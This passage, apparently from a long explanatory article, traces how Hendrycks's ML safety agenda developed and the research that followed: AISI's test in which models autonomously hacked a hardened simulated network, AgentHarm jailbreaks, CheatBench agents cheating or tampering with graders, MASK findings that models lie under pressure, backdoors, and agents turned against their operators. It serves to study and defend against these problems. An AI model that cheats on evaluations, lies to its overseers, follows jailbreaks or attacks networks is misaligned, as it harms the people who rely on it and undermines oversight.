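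Bengio, who also co-chairs the panel, said that three conditions had come together: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. This supports work on several layers, since removing any one condition should have prevented the breach. But the panel also doubts that today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them. Such an agent would look for holes as a human attacker does, so failure rates that assume independence would be a poor guide to its chances of success. Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, called for "system-level assurance" that covers both the AI and the system around it.

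### Protecting a model's surroundings

Hendrycks and colleagues made the systems surrounding ML models a separate research area, systemic safety, and gave three reasons to include cybersecurity in it. ML models run alongside ordinary software, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in that software could take control of a model even if the model itself is sound. Some models may be too dangerous to let spread, so developers will have to keep them on computers that are secure against theft. ML may also make cyberattacks cheaper and more effective, including attacks on power grids and other physical infrastructure.

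The appendix to "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" gave ML for cybersecurity the top rating for neglect, because leading ML conferences published few papers on it. Adversarial robustness, by contrast, was already among the ten most popular topics at those conferences. The appendix also gave ML for cybersecurity the top rating for tractability, because the authors saw easy gains.

Systemic safety also covers the people who decide how to use a model. Nuclear weapons were reliable technology, but misunderstandings during the Cold War still led to several close calls. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose ML tools that forecast events and identify questions leaders have missed. Researchers could test these tools on past crises, using only data from before each crisis. However, leaders might rely on the tools too much or take more risks when using them.

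### Automated hacking since 2021

In 2021, hacking required specialized skills, and neural networks were just learning to write code. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that hacking might require far less skill if someone could fine-tune a leading model for it. Defenders try to make attacks difficult, but this fails if attackers have many options that take almost no effort. The authors called the severity of this risk speculative.

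By the end of 2026, AI models had the capability that "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" described. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company with valuable research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models broke in on every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April of that year.

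Zero Energy was a much harder target. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and planted no weak path for the models to find. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models started without any login for the company's systems and had to gain administrative control of its research division. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of $429 and 42.6 hours. Both are general-purpose models, so an attacker would not need the special fine-tuning that the 2021 authors had in mind.

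The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions will do. Zorz (2026) adds in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network had automated protection on its computers but no human or AI defenders to respond. It was also small, with no cloud services, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones.

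The router mistake matters for layered defense because a single configuration error let the models bypass an outer layer that specialists had planned and whose design the NCSC had helped review. The absence of defenders is a greater limitation of the result. A 15-hour run might give an alert security team time to intervene, though the CISA exercise suggests that some teams would notice nothing.

One way a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber abilities is by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI considers its results for both Astra models consistent with that rating. Such a model is close to the automated attacker imagined in the 2021 agenda, but the rating measures what models can do rather than what criminals have done with them.

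Evidence from real attacks is less dramatic. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were working faster, more persistently, at larger scale and at lower cost. But they were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that a typical attacker could already get. So far the prediction has held up better for the cost and speed of attacks than for their sophistication.

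### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders have also gained. Earlier in November, Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. Developers had patched more than a thousand in one month in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the Internet. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever."

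Hendrycks et al. hoped in 2021 for models that could both flag and repair security flaws. The patch counts suggest real progress, but they are weaker evidence than the Zero Energy test. They don't show how many of the flaws AI found, how serious those flaws were, or how many users installed the fixes. A published patch can even help attackers, who may study it to find the flaw and then look for computers that still lack the patch.

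This makes one piece of the agenda's advice hard to follow. Hendrycks and colleagues urged researchers to focus on "clearly defensive" techniques because offensive and defensive security might become less closely linked. They seem to worry that research on attacks would no longer benefit defenders equally. But their list of defensive techniques includes software that finds vulnerabilities in code, and anyone who runs it learns where to attack. The NCSC found that attackers were using AI frameworks originally built for red teams.

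Other items on the list, such as detecting intruders and writing patches, are easier to justify. For software that finds flaws, a better test is whether the people who can fix a flaw learn of it first and have time to act. For example, Geller (2026) reports in *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities* that Wiz, a security company that Google owns, invited operators of railroads, hospitals and other infrastructure to apply for free AI scans.

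Repair is also harder to automate than attack. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) describes a post by Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, that explains why. An exploit either succeeds or fails, and automated systems learn well from such clear signals. Defenders often have no equivalent signal. They also work on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off remote access or stop the business, so a person has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it.

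Chismon suggests that organizations start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarize reports of new threats, and judge further automation partly by how easily they could reverse a mistake. He considers safe autonomous defense an unsolved research problem. The most useful "clearly defensive" work may therefore be on the steps after someone finds a flaw: checking that a patch works, predicting what else it will break, and undoing it quickly if it fails.

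## The framing in Hendrycks's course and the Center for AI Safety

Hendrycks kept revising the agenda after 2021 in a course and a textbook. He directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does safety research and helps others enter the field.

The first version of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* called its fourth area "External Safety," which the authors later renamed "Systemic Safety." The paper first described alignment as "steering ML systems" and later as "reducing inherent model hazards." The earlier phrase still appears in the abstract on the Center for AI Safety's research page, *CAIS AI Safety Research*.

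Both new terms come from safety engineering. Hendrycks and Mazeika define an inherent hazard as one that a system typically poses, such as the dangerous materials in a chemical plant. A systemic hazard comes from the organization or society around the system, for example through bad management. The new names fit the risk formula better, but they make alignment sound less like a security problem. A chemical in a tank has no intent, but a model that deceives its operators would count as a threat under Hendrycks and Mazeika's definitions.

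### The agenda restated for existential risk

In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), Hendrycks revisited the research areas for readers already worried about existential risk. The 2021 appendix had rated the importance of adversarial robustness at two dots out of three, meaning that progress would directly reduce the risk of "potential permanent catastrophes." The 2022 post raised the rating to three, on the grounds that safe superintelligence requires high reliability.

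Hendrycks also moved proxy gaming from the main problems to a list of possible additional areas, because he saw it as adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and the detection of unplanned abilities, applied to systems that make sequences of decisions. The two changes are probably related, because Hendrycks now gave proxy gaming as the first reason to work on adversarial robustness.

The post also omits the agenda's separate heading for rare extreme events, so adversarial robustness is the only problem under "Robustness." The post therefore emphasizes opponents more than the agenda did, at least in this area.

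Three topics that the agenda had mentioned briefly or left out became research areas:

- **Power-averseness** means training models not to gain more power than a task needs. Power helps with almost any goal, so a capable model has a reason to seek it, and some people have a reason to build models that do. Hendrycks suggests penalties for gaining power, and separate models that estimate how much power an agent will need before it starts. He also lists an awkward objection: what military would want such a model unless its rivals accepted the same limits?
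- **Transparency** research would let people predict what a model will do without testing it, and could expose deception or planted backdoors. Hendrycks rates it as highly important but gives it the lowest mark for tractability. One criticism he lists is that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had spent tens of millions of dollars on it without a solid result.
- **Cooperative AI** would help AI systems work with people and one another. A group of cooperating systems might restrain one that seeks power, provided that the group is stronger. The same skills could help systems collude against people, so Hendrycks prefers to train a general disposition to help strangers, which is of little use to a closed group that depends on secrecy.

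He also limited security work more firmly to defense, writing that it should produce "detectors and not automated pentesters." A pentester, or penetration tester, attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Like the agenda, though, the post includes automatic detection of software flaws as relevant research.

Several topics moved between areas, and some moved again in the course:

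| Topic | 2021 agenda | 2022 post | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare extreme events | Robustness | No separate heading | Safety engineering and robustness |
| Honesty | Monitoring | Alignment | Alignment |
| Proxy gaming | Alignment | Possible additional area | Monitoring |
| Power-seeking | One example under alignment | Alignment | Alignment |
| Cooperative AI | Possible future area | Systemic safety | Systemic safety |

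Each area in the post is also judged on whether research in it would improve safety without making models more capable in general, since a more capable model may bring new dangers. This test became central to CAIS's work. Hendrycks calls the gains in general capability that result from safety research "capabilities externalities."

Hendrycks advises safety researchers not to use the Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, as their main measure of calibration, because it also rewards accuracy. The score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose it rains on five days out of ten. A model that predicts a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. A model that predicts 100% on each wet day and 0% on each dry day is also perfectly calibrated, but scores 0 because it predicts the weather more accurately.

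In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika also suggested a shorter division of the field, with a large share of safety research fitting under AI security, transparency or machine ethics. AI security aims to make models cope with adversaries, transparency helps people understand models, and machine ethics aims to build agents that behave ethically. This division gives security its own area instead of spreading it across the agenda, but forecasting tools and safety culture do not clearly fit in any of the three areas. The course kept the original four areas.

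### The course

Hendrycks spent eight months developing *Introduction to ML Safety*, an online course for people who already know some machine learning. Its schedule starts with an introduction and an optional review of deep learning, followed by three lectures on safety engineering that cover the parts of a risk, models of how accidents happen, and rare extreme events. The four areas come next, and the main discussion of existential risk comes near the end.

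The course's creators acknowledge that nobody knows how closely AI safety resembles the safety of cars, planes or ordinary software. They start with safety engineering because its general lessons have held across many industries. Some of these industries, including information security, "must contend with powerful adversarial actors, not unlike AI safety." The comparison is modest because it requires only that the general lessons also apply to AI.

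The security material runs through three of the four areas. Under robustness, students learn projected gradient descent, a standard way to attack an image classifier. The attacker starts with a small change *δ* to the image and repeats one step:

*δ* ← clip(*δ* + *α* · sign(∇*L*), −*ε*, *ε*)

Here *L* is the model's error, and its gradient ∇*L* measures how the error changes with each pixel value. The attacker moves every value by a small amount *α* in the direction that increases the error, then reduces any change larger than *ε* to *ε*. In adversarial training, the developer runs this attack during training and teaches the model to label the altered images correctly.

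In the monitoring section, the lecture on anomaly detection includes ways to detect adversaries, and another lecture covers trojans, the course's name for backdoors. A defender who knows the general form of the trigger can search for one that makes the model misbehave, then remove the neurons that respond to it. The course links trojans to the "treacherous turn," in which an AI system behaves well until it is in a position to act against its operators. In the systemic safety section, the lecture on cyberdefense covers intrusion detection, malicious programs, automated patching and fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it.

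Students get coding assignments on deep learning, adversarial robustness, anomaly detection, trojans and machine ethics, but not on cyberdefense. Most of the practical work on safety is therefore about attacking models or detecting problems.

An oil and gas engineer with no work experience in ML took the course and reviewed it. He praised its practical, systematic approach and its use of multiple barriers, which he knew from his industry. But he found the four categories fuzzy. He could hardly tell the lecture on rare events from the one on adversaries, since both seemed to be mainly about adversarial training. He also doubted that methods for image classifiers would work on much more powerful systems.

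His harder question was whether ML safety, which includes cyberdefense in the course, is about protecting humanity from misaligned models or protecting models from hijackers. Thomas Woodside, who helped create the course, replied that someone might steal a responsible developer's model and use it irresponsibly, which could contribute to a catastrophe. That explains why one field should study both problems, but they are still different problems, since protecting a model from theft doesn't stop it from having bad goals. One review is little evidence of how students received the course, though the table above supports his complaint about fuzzy categories, since proxy gaming has been in two areas and, for a time, in none.

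Hendrycks's later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), is for a wider audience of students and practitioners in any field, and treats AI safety as a problem for society as well as for ML researchers. It still covers adversarial attacks and proxy gaming as technical challenges, along with safety engineering, complex systems and rare extreme events. It gives more space to governance, competition between developers and the difficulty of collective action, which the 2021 agenda mostly treated as background to technical research.

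### Research at CAIS

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) now describes its mission as reducing "high-consequence, societal-scale risks posed by AI." It has also adopted the rule about capabilities and does not pursue research that makes models safer only by making them more capable. It labels its papers by narrower topics, such as robustness, machine ethics and unlearning, rather than by the four areas. Robustness is the most common label, but the latest paper with that label dates from April 2025.

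Many of the projects still match proposals in the agenda. Under robustness, *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks. It has 110 malicious tasks, or 440 with variations, in 11 categories that include fraud, cybercrime and harassment. To score well, an attack must get past the model's refusals and leave the agent competent enough to finish a task with several steps. Leading models complied with many malicious requests even without a jailbreak, and simple jailbreak templates worked across tasks while leaving the agents' abilities intact.

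The WMDP benchmark (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) takes up a proposal from the monitoring part of the agenda to make models forget dangerous abilities. It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Li, Pan and colleagues also developed CUT, a method that lowers a model's score on these questions while preserving its general language abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned in 2021 that a removed ability might only be hidden. Even if a model scores low, an attacker may still be able to restore the knowledge with further training.

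CAIS's work on systemic safety includes research on model theft. Its newsletter issue *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* describes research with Georgia Tech and Penn on compressing a language model's weights so that a thief could copy them over a limited network connection. The thief would then need only a little extra training to restore the model. A defender who relies on the size of the files to slow down a thief may therefore have less time than expected.

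Proxy gaming has also returned as a separate subject. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents difficult assignments in ten categories, including mathematics and coding, and an opportunity to cheat. An agent might find hidden answers, copy another agent's submission or tamper with the grading. The researchers identify attempts to cheat by examining the agent's actions as well as its score. CheatBench could count as alignment because it concerns a flawed objective, or as monitoring because it detects unwanted behavior.

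The Center for AI Safety also supports outside researchers with free use of a computing cluster and $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks, according to its *Work overview*. This support follows the agenda's call for a larger research community more directly than any single paper does.

### Testing the safety benchmarks

*Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues from CAIS and elsewhere, tested whether safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. It compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, and found that scores on many of the benchmarks closely tracked general capability. If the most capable models nearly always have the best safety scores, a developer can improve the score by building a stronger model, without doing any separate safety work.

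This is a useful check on the agenda, which relied on benchmarks to attract ML researchers. A high correlation shows that a benchmark is a poor guide to where extra safety research is needed. The benchmark may still have some value, because more capable models may really be safer in some respects, for example by making fewer mistakes. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since one with random scores would also have a low correlation.

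With the MASK benchmark (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues apply the lesson to honesty. They argue that many supposed honesty tests instead measure accuracy, meaning whether a model's beliefs are correct. A model can give a wrong answer honestly, or lie when it knows the right one. MASK measures honesty and accuracy separately, including when models are pressured to lie. The Center for AI Safety reports that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that many leading models lied under pressure. For an operator who relies on a model's answers to monitor it, lying is much more worrying than a mistake, because greater capability alone would not fix the lying.

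### Rival states as adversaries

Hendrycks wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. It extends the idea of an adversary to states. It proposes that states deter one another from dangerous AI projects, keep AI that could help make weapons away from rogue actors, and strengthen their own economies and militaries with AI. It calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because a state that tried to dominate through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

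The move from computer security to national security had a precedent in the 2021 paper, whose appendix adapted its categories of risk from a US Department of Defense framework. But the paper treats a weakness in an AI system as something to repair, whereas the new strategy of deterrence by sabotage works only if each side's projects stay open to attack. Better security against thieves and terrorists could also make a project harder for a rival state to sabotage, which would weaken the deterrent.

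*AI Deterrence by Betrayal* (Khoja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) brings this concern back to the models themselves by considering rivals who induce an AI agent to act against the people it works for. As AI becomes central to armies and economies, an agent's loyalty becomes strategically important. This resembles the agenda's warning about planted backdoors, except that the attacker is a state rather than an individual.

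### Use by other researchers

The agenda's influence on Hendrycks's own work is easy to document. He presents the 2022 post as covering many of the same areas, and the course follows the same four headings. The evidence is weaker for individual CAIS projects, because by 2024 researchers had other reasons to study jailbreaks or dangerous knowledge.

Outside CAIS, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a long study mostly by Google researchers, sets out the four problems. It credits Hendrycks and his co-authors with a wider view of safety than the 2016 "Concrete Problems" agenda. Like the course, it discusses safety engineering before AI safety. However, it covers malicious use in a separate chapter, while the 2021 agenda includes malicious use in safety.

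*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses the same four labels for its main approaches to safe and secure AI, so they were probably borrowed. It treats alignment as a separate hard problem. Its version of systemic safety includes running AI on trustworthy software in secure environments, whereas the agenda's version was mainly about using ML to protect the surroundings of AI systems.

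The Swiss cheese diagram in the International AI Safety Report is weaker evidence. Safety engineers used it long before 2021, so it may appear in both documents only because they share a source.
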